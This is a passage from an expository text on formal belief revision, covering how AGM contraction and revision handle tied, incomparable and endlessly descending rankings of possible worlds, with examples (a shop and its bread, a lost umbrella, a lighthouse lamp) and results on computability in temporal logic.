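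There are 24 ways to make these picks, with two options for each of the three pairs of places and three options when all the places are available. Only six of them satisfy the postulates, one for each strict order of the three places. Someone who rolls a die separately for each question therefore has a one in four chance of satisfying them.

In *Rational Belief Revision* (1991), the computer scientist Jon Doyle defends picking. Doyle starts from the economic idea of rationality, on which a rational agent chooses an option they like at least as much as any other. If several options qualify, any of them will do, so two equally rational people could pick differently. On this view, logic does not require belief change to have a single correct result.

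Doyle also gives a theorem that if a person always picks one of their most preferred belief sets, and those sets are always candidates, then the picks satisfy all eight postulates. The umbrella picks are a counterexample. The proof requires only that no rival is strictly better than the chosen candidate. When candidates tie, several meet that condition, so the person can pick different ones on different occasions. The conclusion does hold if the person settles every tie by the same strict order.

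### Breaking the tie with a second criterion

A person can get such an order by consulting a second criterion whenever the first finds no difference. Let τ be the second criterion, and let it give each world outside [K] a whole number smaller than some N, with lower numbers for the worlds to admit first. Each of those worlds then gets the new rank

N · κ(w) + τ(w),

and the worlds of [K] keep rank 0. A difference of one in κ now outweighs any difference in τ, so τ matters only between worlds that κ ranks equally. The result is another ranking function with the same beliefs, and the ranking rule satisfies all eight postulates for every ranking function, so a fixed criterion can't produce the kind of violation that the umbrella picks did.

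In the shop example, τ could be Dalal's count of differing basic sentences. This count ranks "closed, bread" first, so the person who gives up o keeps b.

To break the tie, the person needs more information and has to decide which information counts. Doyle lists several reasons people give for preferring one belief to another. The preferred belief may be more specific, more recent, held for longer or more probable, or it may come from a better authority. These criteria can conflict, and each leaves some beliefs uncompared.

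Doyle and Michael Wellman proved that when there are more than two options, no general method can combine such criteria while meeting five reasonable conditions. Their theorem adapts one that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting.

- The method works for any set of criteria and produces a consistent order.
- If some criterion strictly prefers one option and none strictly prefers the other, the combined order prefers it too.
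- How the combined order ranks two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- If any criterion compares two options, the combined order compares them as well.

Consulting criteria in a fixed sequence violates the fourth condition, because the first criterion overrides the others wherever it does not produce a tie. This matters little to someone who already accepts the ranking function and wants help only with its ties. But if they need several further criteria to settle those ties, Doyle and Wellman's problem arises again among those criteria.

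Strict orders can also make too much of small differences. Doyle illustrates this with a method by the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel, which ranks one set of beliefs above another if it contains the most valuable belief they don't share. Suppose someone puts 1,001 beliefs of roughly equal value in a strict order, then has to give up either the most valuable one or all the others. Under Nebel's method, they give up the other thousand.

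A tie-breaker can satisfy every postulate and still be a bad reason for belief. If the person at the shop always breaks ties alphabetically, they will keep b, because "closed, bread" comes before "closed, no bread". They will then believe there is bread in a shop that may be closed, although nothing they know supports this.

### A ranking with no ties, and a ranking with almost nothing else

The case against picking worlds is stronger for revision than for contraction. Suppose that a person believes ¬α and then learns α. By the Levi identity, they first give up ¬α and then add α. If they use maxichoice and admit a single world w when giving up ¬α, then α is true at w and false throughout [K]. Adding α removes all the worlds of [K], so w is the only one left. Every sentence is either true or false at w, so the person now has an opinion about everything. ∎

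In *Inside the Black Box*, Sven Ove Hansson (2017) gives an example of how strange this is. Hansson believed that there was milk in the fridge, opened it and found none. Someone who revised by picking a single world would stop believing in the milk and also form a firm opinion on whether Socrates had the hiccups on his sixth birthday.

The oddity appears before the person adds the new belief. Let p be "there is milk in the fridge" and q be "Socrates had the hiccups". Any candidate for giving up p contains either "p or q" or "p or not-q", because p is true in every world in [K] and either q or not-q is true in the one added world. Alchourrón and Makinson noticed this in 1982 and called it "rather counterintuitive" when q has nothing to do with the person's other beliefs.

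At the other extreme, suppose that all the worlds outside [K] tie at rank 1. A person who gives up ¬α then admits every world where α is true, which is full meet contraction. Adding α again removes the worlds of [K], and leaves all the α-worlds there are. The sentences true at all of them are the logical consequences of α, so

K∗α = Cn({α}). ∎

The person has learned α and forgotten everything else. Someone who revised this way after finding no milk in the fridge would no longer have any view about who wrote *The Tempest*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this operation still satisfies the AGM postulates for revision, which do not protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

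The two proofs also show that a person can suspend judgement about something after a surprise only if at least two worlds outside [K] tie. A surprise here means learning an α that contradicts their beliefs, after which the worlds they consider possible are the lowest-ranked α-worlds. They have no opinion about β exactly when β is true at some of these worlds and false at others, so at least two worlds must share the lowest rank. The person who sees the "closed" sign has no view about the bread only because the two "closed" worlds tie. With the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, they would be convinced that there was bread inside.

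Ties must therefore be very common in any realistic ranking. Someone with no opinion on k basic sentences, or on any combination of them, must give at least 2ᵏ worlds the same rank. In a language of ten basic sentences, a person who learns they were wrong about one and has no idea about the other nine must give 512 worlds the same rank.

### Ties among the worlds of [K]

Every world of [K] has rank 0, so these worlds always tie. Hansson objects that people find some of the possibilities their beliefs leave open more plausible than others. Hansson has no settled belief about whether the exoplanet Proxima Centauri b has intelligent life, but finds it more plausible that it does not. Because the worlds of [K] tie, the ranking cannot represent this difference.

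Under Spohn's stricter standard for belief, a person can find one possibility less surprising than another and still suspend judgement between them. If the person believes a claim only when its negation has a rank above 2, then worlds with life on the planet can have rank 1 and worlds without it rank 0, and the person still suspends judgement about whether the planet has life.

In an example from *Descriptor Revision* (Hansson 2014), Hansson knows almost nothing about a neighbour, John, then hears that John takes a taxi home every day and concludes that John must be rich. The new information is compatible with everything Hansson believed, so under AGM the only change is to discard the worlds in which John doesn't take a taxi home every day. Hansson could reach the conclusion this way only by already believing that if John takes a taxi home every day, he is rich.

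Now suppose Hansson had instead heard that John takes a taxi home every day and is a driver by profession. The conditional belief would still apply, so Hansson would still have to conclude that John is rich, which is absurd. People would naturally guess that John is rich in the first case and not in the second. These guesses require choosing between worlds that were open to them before they heard anything about John, but the AGM rule treats all those worlds alike.

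### Returning several results

A person or program could also report every acceptable result instead of choosing between tied worlds. For the shop, there would be two ways to accept that it is closed, one with bread inside and one without.

Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, develop a theory of this kind. They use a relation that holds between a belief set G, a sentence A and a belief set H when H is a possible revision of G by A, rather than a function that gives a single new belief set for each G and A. They require that there is always at least one possible revision, that every possible revision contains A, and that if A is compatible with G, the only possible revision is the ordinary expansion. Two further axioms connect revision by one sentence to revision by others. If we also assume that there is never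 more than one possible revision, the axioms become equivalent to AGM's.

Giving one result for each tied world satisfies all their axioms. The least obvious axiom is that if no possible revision by "A or B" rules out A, then each possible revision by A comes from adding A to one of them. Suppose that "A or B" contradicts the person's beliefs and that each possible revision consists of one of the lowest-ranked worlds where "A or B" is true. If none of these revisions rules out A, then A is true at all of those worlds. They are therefore exactly the lowest-ranked A-worlds, so the possible revisions by A are the same as those by "A or B".

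Lindström and Rabinowicz themselves get several results differently, by allowing a person to be unable to compare two beliefs, which is not the same as holding them equally firmly. When a person can compare all their beliefs, the construction gives a single revision, and tied worlds go into it together. For the shop, their method therefore agrees with the Principle of Indifference if the person regards the two "closed" worlds as equally surprising, and gives two results only if the person can't compare them.

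When there is a tie, Doyle's contraction also returns several results, namely all the most preferred belief sets, any one of which the person could rationally adopt. We can get the cautious result by keeping only what these belief sets have in common, but we can't recover the belief sets from the cautious result. In the shop example, we can't tell from "if open, then bread" whether the person was choosing between two belief sets or had only one in mind.

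The extra information helps someone predict what the person will do. They may learn that the person will come to believe either that there is bread or that there is none. It is less clear what the information means for the person, who can't believe both results. If the person believes neither, they are in the same position as someone who kept only the common part. Lindström and Rabinowicz raise a similar question about a related proposal, which describes a person by a class of orderings. They ask whether the person vacillates between the orderings or has an indeterminate state of mind, and prefer to say that the person has one incomplete ordering.

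Several results are also harder to work with. If every change leaves two possible results, ten changes can produce 1,024 possible belief sets to track. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it unrealistic to assume that every change has a single result, but notes that the assumption makes models much simpler, especially to compute.

### Is the common part any good?

Doyle and Hansson both doubt that a person who can't choose between several good belief sets should adopt only the beliefs those sets share. Doyle calls this policy "skeptical" and observes that the shared part is usually not one of the person's preferred belief sets. If someone holds x and y equally firmly and must give up "x and y", under the AGM rule they give up both, although keeping either one would be better by their own standards.

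Hansson makes the point with a game show. A contestant wins a choice between a Porsche and a Lamborghini, each with 50 litres of petrol, and can't decide. The host therefore awards what the two prizes have in common, the 50 litres of petrol.

Unlike prizes, belief sets include their logical consequences. Someone who can't choose between believing that they own a Porsche and believing that they own a Lamborghini keeps more than the petrol, because they still believe that they own one of the two cars. If they want their beliefs to be true, the common part is never worse than the candidates, because it is true in every world where at least one of them is. It is less informative than each candidate but at least as probable.

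Hansson replies to this kind of defence with another case. Ibraham is choosing between Catholic, Lutheran, Sunni and Shia beliefs and Spinoza's pantheism, and cares about guidance and peace of mind. The first four appeal to him equally, and more than pantheism does. But believing only what the four have in common would be much worse for him than pantheism, because he would believe that there was only one road to salvation without knowing which. The philosopher Tor Sandqvist had already made the general point that even if every belief set in one group is better than every belief set in another, the beliefs common to the first group may not be better than those common to the second.

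Whether the common part is a good result therefore depends on what a belief set is for. Ibraham wants guidance and comfort, and for those purposes a partial answer can be worse than a different but complete one. The person at the shop wants to know whether there is bread and has no evidence either way. If they pick b, they will be wrong in one of the two tied worlds, and they had no reason to favour the other.

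Doyle would let a person's practical interests count in general, since some beliefs are harmful to hold. Winston Smith, the hero of *1984*, would be safer without some of what he knows. But once a person may prefer to believe less, they need not choose among the candidates. Someone who would rather not believe y might drop it when asked to give up an unrelated x that they never believed, which violates vacuity. Doyle shows that such a person can also violate extensionality, recovery and both conjunctive postulates.

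Sometimes the common part doesn't meet a requirement that every candidate meets. Hansson imagines a judge, Susan, who is convinced that the accused killed the victim but can't tell whether it was murder or voluntary manslaughter. The law doesn't allow her to convict him without saying which, so she needs to believe that it was murder or to believe that it was manslaughter. Two belief sets would satisfy this requirement, but on this question they share only the belief that it was one or the other, which she already held. Contraction doesn't have this problem, because if no candidate contains α, their common part doesn't either. Revision by a single sentence avoids it for a similar reason.

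### Hansson's objection to the candidates

Hansson's main objection would apply even if keeping the common part were always harmless. We can justify compromising between several belief sets if each is a reasonable place to end up and the person can't decide between them, but none of the candidates is reasonable. A person who finds no milk in the fridge does not hesitate between belief sets that each connect the milk to Socrates's hiccups. In Grove's version, which selects worlds, they would have to hesitate between belief sets that each settle every question.

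The problem is worse in a language with infinitely many basic sentences. Hansson proves that there are then infinitely many candidates for giving up any belief that isn't a logical truth, and that no finite list of sentences can express any of them. Even when the person's beliefs before and after the change each follow from a single sentence, the construction uses infinitely many infinite objects. Hansson calls this a "detour into Cantor's paradise", after the mathematician who founded the theory of infinite sets.

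Limiting the language to finitely many basic sentences removes the infinities, but it also limits what a person can believe. Hansson believes that fewer than 50 paintings by Vermeer survive, and so also that fewer than 51 survive, fewer than 52, and so on. These are infinitely many different beliefs, and a finite language can't distinguish them all.

One could answer that the candidates are only a calculating device. Nobody claims that people think about them, and the contraction they produce may be sensible. Hansson agrees that a strange mechanism can give correct results, but thinks it can't then also explain why they are correct. Learning that "if open, then bread" is in both of two belief sets that nobody should hold doesn't tell someone why they should keep it.

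### Choosing a whole outcome directly

Hansson's alternative is to choose among belief sets that the person could end up with. In *Maximal and perimaximal contraction*, Hansson (2013) starts from the idea that only some of the logically closed parts of K are viable results of giving something up, and that the person should select among those. Descriptor revision, which Hansson introduced the following year, goes further. The input is a condition on the new belief set, such as "contains p", "does not contain p", or "contains p or contains q". The person has a set of possible outcomes in a fixed order, with their present beliefs first, and adopts the first outcome that meets the condition. No two outcomes share a place in the order, so the person never has to combine tied outcomes. For Susan, the condition is "contains 'it was murder' or contains 'it was manslaughter'", and the first belief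 set that meets it gives her a verdict.

Hansson (2015) proves in *A Monoselective Presentation of AGM Revision* that AGM revision is a special case of this approach. For the shop, with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 2, the order could be as follows.

| Place | Outcome | Open worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, with bread | "open, bread" |
| 2 | open, without bread | "open, no bread" |
| 3 | closed, no opinion about bread | "closed, bread"; "closed, no bread" |
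| 4 | closed, with bread | "closed, bread" |
| 5 | closed, without bread | "closed, no bread" |

A person who learns something goes down the list and stops at the first outcome that contains it. If they learn that the shop is closed, they stop at the third outcome. If they learn that it is closed with bread inside, they stop at the fourth. The order of the fourth and fifth outcomes is arbitrary, but it never affects a revision, because any sentence in both is also in the third.

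The same construction works for any ranking of finitely many worlds. K∗α consists of the sentences true at all the lowest-ranked α-worlds, so the worlds of each outcome have the same rank. Conversely, any non-empty set of worlds with the same rank gives an outcome, because the person could learn the sentence true at exactly those worlds. The construction puts outcomes with lower-ranked worlds first, puts larger sets before smaller ones within a rank, and breaks any remaining ties arbitrarily.

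Now suppose the person learns α. The outcomes that contain α are the sets of same-ranked worlds in which α is true throughout. The earliest of them have worlds of the lowest rank at which α is ever true. Among these, the set of all the α-worlds of that rank is larger than any other, so it comes first, and it is the set of worlds of K∗α. ∎

Hansson also proves the converse, by listing the conditions under which a direct choice gives an AGM revision. K must come first, and an outcome must come before any stronger outcome that includes it. If two outcomes are compatible, what they have in common must also be an outcome. Finally, Hansson treats two outcomes as tied, meaning equally plausible, when their common part is an outcome, and requires that anything between two tied outcomes in the order be tied with both.

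Suspending judgement about the bread is therefore a separate outcome, ranked ahead of both outcomes that take a side. A person can adopt it without passing through two unreasonable belief sets. Hansson concludes that the theorem "partly defuses" the conflict between AGM revision and direct choice. But the theorem does not make the conditions attractive in themselves. In the 2014 paper, Hansson had already called two of the conditions needed for a similar theorem "quite strong and arguably implausible". One of them requires that adding any sentence to an outcome gives another outcome, and Hansson uses the taxi example to argue against a weaker version of it.

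The recasting also fails for contraction when worlds tie. *Back to basics* (2019) cites a paper whose title is *AGM contraction is not reconstructible as a descriptor operation*, and the shop gives a short proof that no fixed order of outcomes will do. A person who gives up o ends with "if open, then bread" as their strongest belief. They could have ended with b instead, since neither belief set contains o, so the order must put "if open, then bread" before b. The same person who gives up "if bread, then open" ends with b as their strongest belief. Neither belief set contains "if bread, then open", so the order must now put b before "if open, then bread". No order can do both. ∎

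Only ties cause this problem. If no two worlds outside [K] share a rank, the person can list K first, then K's candidates in the order of the worlds they add, and the first belief set in the list without α is always K÷α. If u and v tie, the candidate that adds both must come before the one that adds only u when both are counterexamples, but after it when only u is.

A person can still reach every AGM contraction with one direct choice, by choosing the outcome of accepting ¬α and then applying the Harper identity. The identity does combine two belief sets, but these are what the person believes now and what they would believe on accepting ¬α, and each is reasonable in its own circumstances. Hansson also thinks that the only credible examples of contraction without new information are hypothetical, as when someone drops a belief for the sake of argument. If so, it is natural to start with revision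 and derive contraction from it.

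## Incomparable worlds, near-ties and rankings with no minimum

When worlds tie, the ranking rule still gives an answer, even if people dispute whether it is a good one. Other cases break the assumptions behind the rule. A person may be unable to compare two worlds, or may ignore small differences in rank. They may also find every counterexample more surprising than some other, so that none is least surprising. Even when a least surprising counterexample exists, there may be too many worlds to search.

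### Worlds that a person cannot compare

The person in the umbrella example believes their umbrella is at home. If it isn't, they must have left it at the office (u), on the bus (v) or in the café (x). They would be less surprised to find it on the bus than in the café, but they can't say how the office compares with either.

Without a full ranking, the natural substitute for the rule is to admit each counterexample unless another is less surprising.

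| Belief given up | Counterexamples | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|
| It is neither at the office nor in the café | u, x | u, x |
| It is at home | u, v, x | u, v |

"It is at home" is the conjunction of "it is neither at the office nor in the café" and "it is not on the bus". A person who gives up the conjunction accepts that it might be at the office, so they lose "it is neither at the office nor in the café". Conjunctive inclusion then requires that whatever survives this change also survives giving up "it is neither at the office nor in the café" alone. But "it is not in the café" survives only the first change, because the bus is less surprising than the café but the office is not.

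Conjunctive overlap still holds, because the proof of it for rankings never needed every two worlds to be comparable.

With finitely many worlds and transitive comparisons, a weaker form of conjunctive inclusion, which logicians call cautious monotonicity, also holds. If β survives giving up "α and β", then everything that survives this change also survives giving up α alone. To see why, suppose a world w is unbeaten among the counterexamples to α, but some counterexample to "α and β" beats it. Then, by finiteness and transitivity, some unbeaten counterexample z to the conjunction beats w. Since β survives, it is true at z, so α is false there. But then z is a counterexample to α that beats w, a contradiction. Cautious monotonicity doesn't apply to the umbrella example, because the person who gives up "it is at home" also loses "it is not on the bus".

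I find it hard to call this person irrational. To satisfy conjunctive inclusion, they would have to place the office somewhere in the order, which would misrepresent what they think. If they put it level with the café, they would no longer admit the office when they give up "it is at home". If they put it level with the bus, they would no longer admit the café when the choice is between the office and the café.

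A tie differs from incomparability. If the office tied with the café, the bus would beat both. *Constructive Preference Relations* (Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a condition called mirroring, which requires incomparable worlds to behave like tied ones. If neither of two worlds beats the other, any world that beats one must also beat the other.

Mirroring sorts the worlds into tiers. Suppose that x and y are incomparable, and so are y and z. If either x or z beat the other, it would also have to beat y, which it doesn't, so x and z are incomparable too. As long as no worlds beat one another in a circle, the tiers form a single order, which is a ranking. Gaißer and colleagues show that in a wide class of expressive logics, every contraction that satisfies all eight postulates comes from a ranking of this kind. Anyone who wants to allow real incomparability therefore has to weaken the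 postulates or, like Lindström and Rabinowicz, allow a contraction to have several results.

### Differences too small to count

The same pattern can arise when every world has a rank. Suppose that the bus has rank 5, the office 6 and the café 7, and that the person ignores differences of at most 1. The office is then level with both the bus and the café, but the bus is less surprising than the café. "Level with" is therefore not transitive, and conjunctive inclusion fails for the same two beliefs as before.

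An order in which one thing beats another only when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold is a semiorder. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe perception. A person may be unable to tell a weight from a slightly heavier one, or that one from a third that is slightly heavier again, yet still be able to tell the first from the third. Two conditions characterise semiorders, apart from the requirement that nothing beats itself:

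- If a beats b and c beats d, then a beats d or c beats b.
- If a beats b and b beats c, then for any d, either a beats d or d beats c.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that any order of finitely many things that meets these conditions can be produced by giving each thing a number and treating two things as tied when their numbers differ by no more than a fixed amount.

Raidl and Rott's *Threshold-based belief change* (2023) shows how such thresholds arise from ranking theory itself. It starts from the stricter standard for belief, under which a person with threshold z leaves open every world with rank z or lower. To give up α, the person lowers the ranks of all the counterexamples to α by the same amount, until the lowest of them has some rank n between 0 and z.

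With z = 1, the person who gives up "it is at home" can choose n = 1 or n = 0.

| World | Rank before | Rank after, n = 1 | Rank after, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| office | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| café | 7 | 3 | 2 |

With n = 1 they admit only the bus, and with n = 0 they admit the bus and the office. In general, they admit every counterexample whose rank is at most z − n above the lowest. Spohn prefers n = 0, which leaves α and its negation both at rank 0. Raidl and Rott point out that this choice carries the greatest risk of losing other beliefs. The choice n = z, which gives up the fewest beliefs, satisfies all eight AGM postulates. Near-ties can therefore be ignored if giving up α only requires that its negation no longer be disbelieved, but not if its negation must become as plausible as α.

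When n is below z, conjunctive inclusion can fail, and Raidl and Rott replace it with two weaker postulates.

- Disjunctive rationality: either everything that survives giving up "α and β" survives giving up α, or everything that survives giving up "α and β" survives giving up β.
- Semitransitivity: if β survives giving up "α and β", and γ survives giving up "β and γ", then for any δ, either δ survives giving up "α and δ" or γ survives giving up "γ and δ".

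Disjunctive rationality holds because the lowest counterexample to "α and β" is also the lowest counterexample to one of the two. If it is α, any counterexample to α that is close enough to the lowest to be admitted is also close enough when the person gives up the conjunction. To explain semitransitivity, we can say that β is clearly firmer than α when β survives giving up "α and β". If γ is also clearly firmer than β, the gap between α and γ is more than twice the margin, so any δ must be clearly firmer than α or clearly less firm than γ.

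Raidl and Rott prove that, with finitely many worlds, a contraction satisfies the first six postulates, conjunctive overlap and these two if and only if some ranking with some threshold generates it. Contractions that allow other patterns of incomparability can violate these postulates. Suppose that a beats b, c beats d, and no other pair is comparable. Someone choosing between a and d admits both, as does someone choosing between b and c. But someone choosing among all four admits only a and c, which violates disjunctive rationality.

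A threshold has a stronger effect on revision. Suppose "open, bread" has rank 0, "open, no bread" has rank 1, each "closed" world has rank 2, and z is 1. The person believes that the shop is open but has no opinion about bread. If they learn that there is no bread, they lower the ranks of the worlds without bread equally until the lowest is 0. "Open, no bread" then has rank 0 and "closed, no bread" has rank 1, so they no longer believe that the shop is open. Like Goodman and Salow's coin-flipper, they have lost a belief by learning something compatible with everything they believed. This seems reasonable, since an empty shelf is some reason to suspect that the shop is closed.

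The Levi identity would lead to a different result. The person didn't believe that there was bread, so they have nothing to give up before adding "no bread", and they would still believe that the shop is open. Raidl and Rott conclude that both the Levi and the Harper identity fail when z is above 0. They explain that a person only has to find the negation of α plausible enough to stop believing α, but has to find a belief maximally plausible to adopt it.

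### No least surprising counterexample

Someone believes that a lighthouse lamp will never burn out. For every n there is a world in which it burns out on day n, and later failures would surprise them less. If failure on day n has rank 1 + 1/n, the ranks are 2, 1.5, 1.33… and fall towards 1 without reaching it.

If this person tries to give up "the lamp will never burn out", the ranking rule requires them to admit the lowest-ranked counterexamples. No counterexample is ranked lowest, because for any day the lamp might burn out there is a later, less surprising one. They therefore admit nothing and go on believing that the lamp will never burn out, so the rule violates success.

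Spohn's version of contraction can handle this case because it works with propositions instead of worlds. It allows ranks to be any non-negative real numbers, and requires only that a union of finitely many propositions has the lowest of their ranks. We can then give "the lamp will burn out some day" the rank 1, which the ranks of the single days approach. To give up α, the person subtracts κ(¬α) from the rank of every proposition that implies ¬α. The rank of "the lamp will burn out some day" falls to 0, so they no longer believe that it never will.

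But "it will burn out on day n" falls only to 1/n, which is above 0, so for each day the person still believes that the lamp won't burn out on that day. Together these beliefs imply that it never will, but the person doesn't believe that. Their beliefs are closed under finite conjunctions but not infinite ones. If they later learn that the lamp will burn out, they will believe this and still believe, of each day, that it won't burn out on that day. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, but there is no world where all of them are true.

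One way to avoid this is to require whole-number ranks for worlds, since every non-empty set of whole numbers has a lowest member. The lamp's ranks can then fall only a finite number of times, so from some day N onwards they stay the same. A person who gives up the belief that the lamp will never fail then considers failure possible on any day from N onwards, and believes that the lamp will last until then. This is a minor drawback, since few people would find failure on day 10,000 more surprising than failure on day 10,001.

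Whole-number ranks are not always enough. Suppose someone would be more surprised the longer it takes to rain, and most surprised if it never rained again. If a first rainfall n days from now has rank n, the days use up every whole number. "Never" would then have to share a rank with some day or have rank ∞, which would mean the person could never give up the belief that it will rain. Ordinals solve this by continuing the whole numbers with an infinite number ω, then ω + 1 and so on, so "never" can have rank ω. Every non-empty set of ordinals still has a lowest member.

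Spohn notes that extending the law of unions to infinitely many propositions requires ranks of this kind. The rank of a union is the lowest of its propositions' ranks, and if ranks could fall forever, some infinite collections of propositions would have no lowest rank.

### The limit assumption

A less restrictive remedy is to assume that whenever a sentence is true at some world, there is a lowest-ranked world where it is true. This is the limit assumption, which comes from David Lewis's work on conditionals, where he rejected it. If a line is under an inch long and we ask what would be true if it were longer than an inch, no length over an inch is closest to the actual one, because there is always a shorter length that is still over an inch.

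Whether the assumption holds depends on the language as well as the order, because it concerns only sets of worlds that a sentence can describe. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* illustrates this with integers as worlds, where smaller integers come first. If every sentence has the form "the number is at least n", the lowest world is always n, but if every sentence has the form "the number is at most n", there is never a lowest world.

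The same paper shows what can go wrong without the assumption, using infinitely many basic sentences. In its example, the worlds of [K] come first. Among the rest, worlds with more true basic sentences come before worlds with fewer, and those with infinitely many come last. Suppose a sentence contradicts K and is true at a world with finitely many true basic sentences. Since the sentence contains only finitely many basic sentences, we can make another one true that it doesn't contain and reach an earlier world where the sentence still holds, so no world where it holds is first. The revision that this order generates adds the new sentence to the old beliefs, even when the result is a contradiction.

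*A General Katsuno-Mendelzon-Style Characterization of AGM Belief Base Revision* (2021) proves that the existence of lowest worlds follows from the postulate that revising by a consistent sentence gives a consistent result. Someone who starts from the postulates therefore doesn't need to assume separately that lowest worlds exist, but someone who starts from a ranking has to check that they do.

A third remedy is to rank propositions directly, without deriving their ranks from those of worlds. Huber gives an example in which the worlds are the real numbers and the propositions are the sets that are countable or have a countable complement. Every non-empty countable set has rank 1 and every uncountable set has rank 0. No ranking of worlds could produce this, because each single number would have rank 1 and so the set of all numbers would too, but that set has rank 0.

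The example also shows that whole numbers help only if a proposition has the rank of its lowest world. It resembles the case of an infinitely fine dart, where a person can disbelieve that the dart will land on any given point while believing that it will land somewhere, just as each point can have probability 0. This seems acceptable for the dart, but it is harder to accept for the lamp, because the person is supposed to be considering when the lamp might fail and yet rules out every day. If we want contraction to return a set of worlds that the person takes seriously, we need whole numbers, ordinals or the limit assumption.

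### Orders that go round in circles

The limit assumption is one of two conditions in a general theorem from *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*. The theorem covers every logic in which a sentence is true or false at each world and follows from others when it is true at every world where they are all true. According to the theorem, a revision satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if it picks the lowest worlds in a suitable comparison of all pairs of worlds. In general, this comparison need not be transitive.

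We can adapt the paper's example to the umbrella. Suppose that when the person learns that it is in one of two places, they choose the office over the bus, the bus over the café, and the café over the office. Their language has sentences for each place and for each pair of these three, such as "it is at the office or on the bus", but any sentence that is true at all three is also true at home. Such a sentence is compatible with their beliefs, so if they learn it, they go on thinking that the umbrella is at home. They never have to choose among all three places, so they satisfy every postulate.

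The circle would matter if they could say "it is at the office, on the bus or in the café", because every place on that list ranks below another. The paper proves that in any logic that can express "or" between sentences, a transitive order can represent every revision that satisfies the postulates.

Circles remain possible in weaker languages such as Horn logic, which many databases and rule-based programs use. Horn logic has sentences like "if p and q, then r", but it cannot in general express "p or q". For these logics the paper replaces transitivity with a weaker condition. If a sentence is true in worlds w and v, w is one of the lowest worlds where it is true, and v is at least as good as w, then v is also one of the lowest.

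### Searching through the worlds

In a finite language the lowest counterexample always exists, but finding it can take a long time. With n basic sentences there are 2ⁿ worlds. A computer checking a billion worlds per second would need about 13 days for 50 basic sentences and about 40 trillion years for 100.

If the ranking has a short description, the computer doesn't need to list the worlds. Under Dalal's method of counting differences, for example, it can check whether α has a counterexample of rank k or lower. This is a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether any world meets a given list of conditions. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but modern programs solve many large ones. With 100 basic sentences there are at most 101 ranks, so the computer can find the lowest rank that contains a counterexample in seven checks by halving the range each time. A belief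 ψ survives if one further check finds no counterexample of that rank at which ψ is false.

Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that Dalal's method has exactly this level of difficulty, where the number of satisfiability questions grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. They also showed that several rival methods are harder, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Some of these methods compare worlds by which basic sentences change instead of by how many, which leaves many worlds incomparable. The computer then can't search by repeatedly halving a range of ranks. To confirm that no world beats a given one, it has to rule out every world that might.

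Repeated belief changes can be even harder. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) represents the configuration of a computing machine as a ranking function, so that successive changes can carry out the machine's steps.

### Beliefs about an endless future

With infinitely many worlds, it is not obvious that a computer can carry out a contraction. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, study this question for linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how software and hardware should behave. The logic adds "at the next step" and "until" to the usual connectives, and from these we can define "eventually" and "always". A world is an infinite sequence of states, one for each step, and each state determines which basic sentences are true at that step. If the only basic sentence is "Mauricio swims" and each step is a day, a world determines whether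 Mauricio swims on each of infinitely many days.

Each candidate way of giving up a belief adds one such calendar to [K]. We need only consider calendars that eventually repeat in a cycle, because every consistent sentence is true of at least one of them, and any two differ on some sentence.

A computer needs a finite description of the person's beliefs, but a finite list of sentences is not always enough. For example, no such list can express that Mauricio swims today, in two days, in four days and so on. Klumpp and Ribeiro instead use Büchi automata, machines with finitely many states that read an infinite sequence and accept it if they pass through marked states infinitely often. The person believes whatever is true of every calendar that the automaton accepts. Neither this nor any other finite method can represent every belief set, because there are uncountably many belief sets and only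 countably many finite descriptions.

In their example, a person believes that Mauricio swims infinitely often, and that from some point on, whenever he swims, he swims again within two days. The person considers a calendar more plausible the sooner Mauricio first swims in it. They then give up the belief that he swims infinitely often. The counterexamples are the calendars with finitely many swimming days, and the most plausible of these are the ones in which he swims today. The person adds all of these most plausible counterexamples to the calendars they consider possible, and the computer does so in one step by joining an automaton for them to the original one. The person still believes that Mauricio will swim eventually. They also keep the belief about two days, because each added calendar has a last swimming day, after which nothing can violate that belief.

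Most contractions of this person's beliefs cannot be computed. For each n, there is a calendar in which Mauricio swims only once, n days from now. It is the only counterexample to the person's belief that "if Mauricio swims n days from now, he swims on at least two days". We can rank these one-swim calendars ahead of all other counterexamples, in any sequence. To give up a belief, the person then admits the first one-swim calendar that is a counterexample to it, or uses their old order if there is none. Every sequence gives a contraction that satisfies all eight postulates, and different sequences give different contractions. There are uncountably many sequences but only countably many programs, so only countably many of these contractions can be computed.

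Klumpp and Ribeiro prove this for every belief set with infinitely many non-equivalent beliefs, in temporal logic and many other expressive logics. Restricting which belief sets a person can have doesn't help unless each contains only finitely many non-equivalent beliefs. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody could write down most of those sequences either, and an order that a person can describe may still give a computable contraction.

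### Checking that a minimum exists

Klumpp and Ribeiro describe such orders with an automaton that reads two calendars side by side and accepts the pair if the second is more plausible than the first. From this automaton and any sentence, a computer can build another automaton that accepts the most plausible calendars in which the sentence is false. The resulting contraction is computable and satisfies all eight postulates if the order meets the mirroring condition and the limit assumption.

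The limit assumption allows some endless descents. Gaißer and colleagues give an example, restated here with Mauricio. Take the family of calendars in which he swims for an even number of days, misses one day, and swims every day after that. Let longer first runs be more plausible than shorter ones, and let all calendars outside the family tie as more plausible than any in it. The calendars in the family then become more plausible without end. But a single sentence of temporal logic can't distinguish long even runs from long odd ones, so any sentence true of infinitely many calendars in the family is also true of one outside it, which is among the most plausible.

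Gaißer and colleagues prove that a computer can always check mirroring, in time that grows exponentially with the size of the automaton, but can't always check the limit assumption. Their proof uses simple computing machines whose tape has a fixed length. A calendar with enough basic sentences can encode a machine's configuration, meaning its internal state, tape contents and position on the tape. They make each configuration less plausible than the one the machine reaches in its next step.

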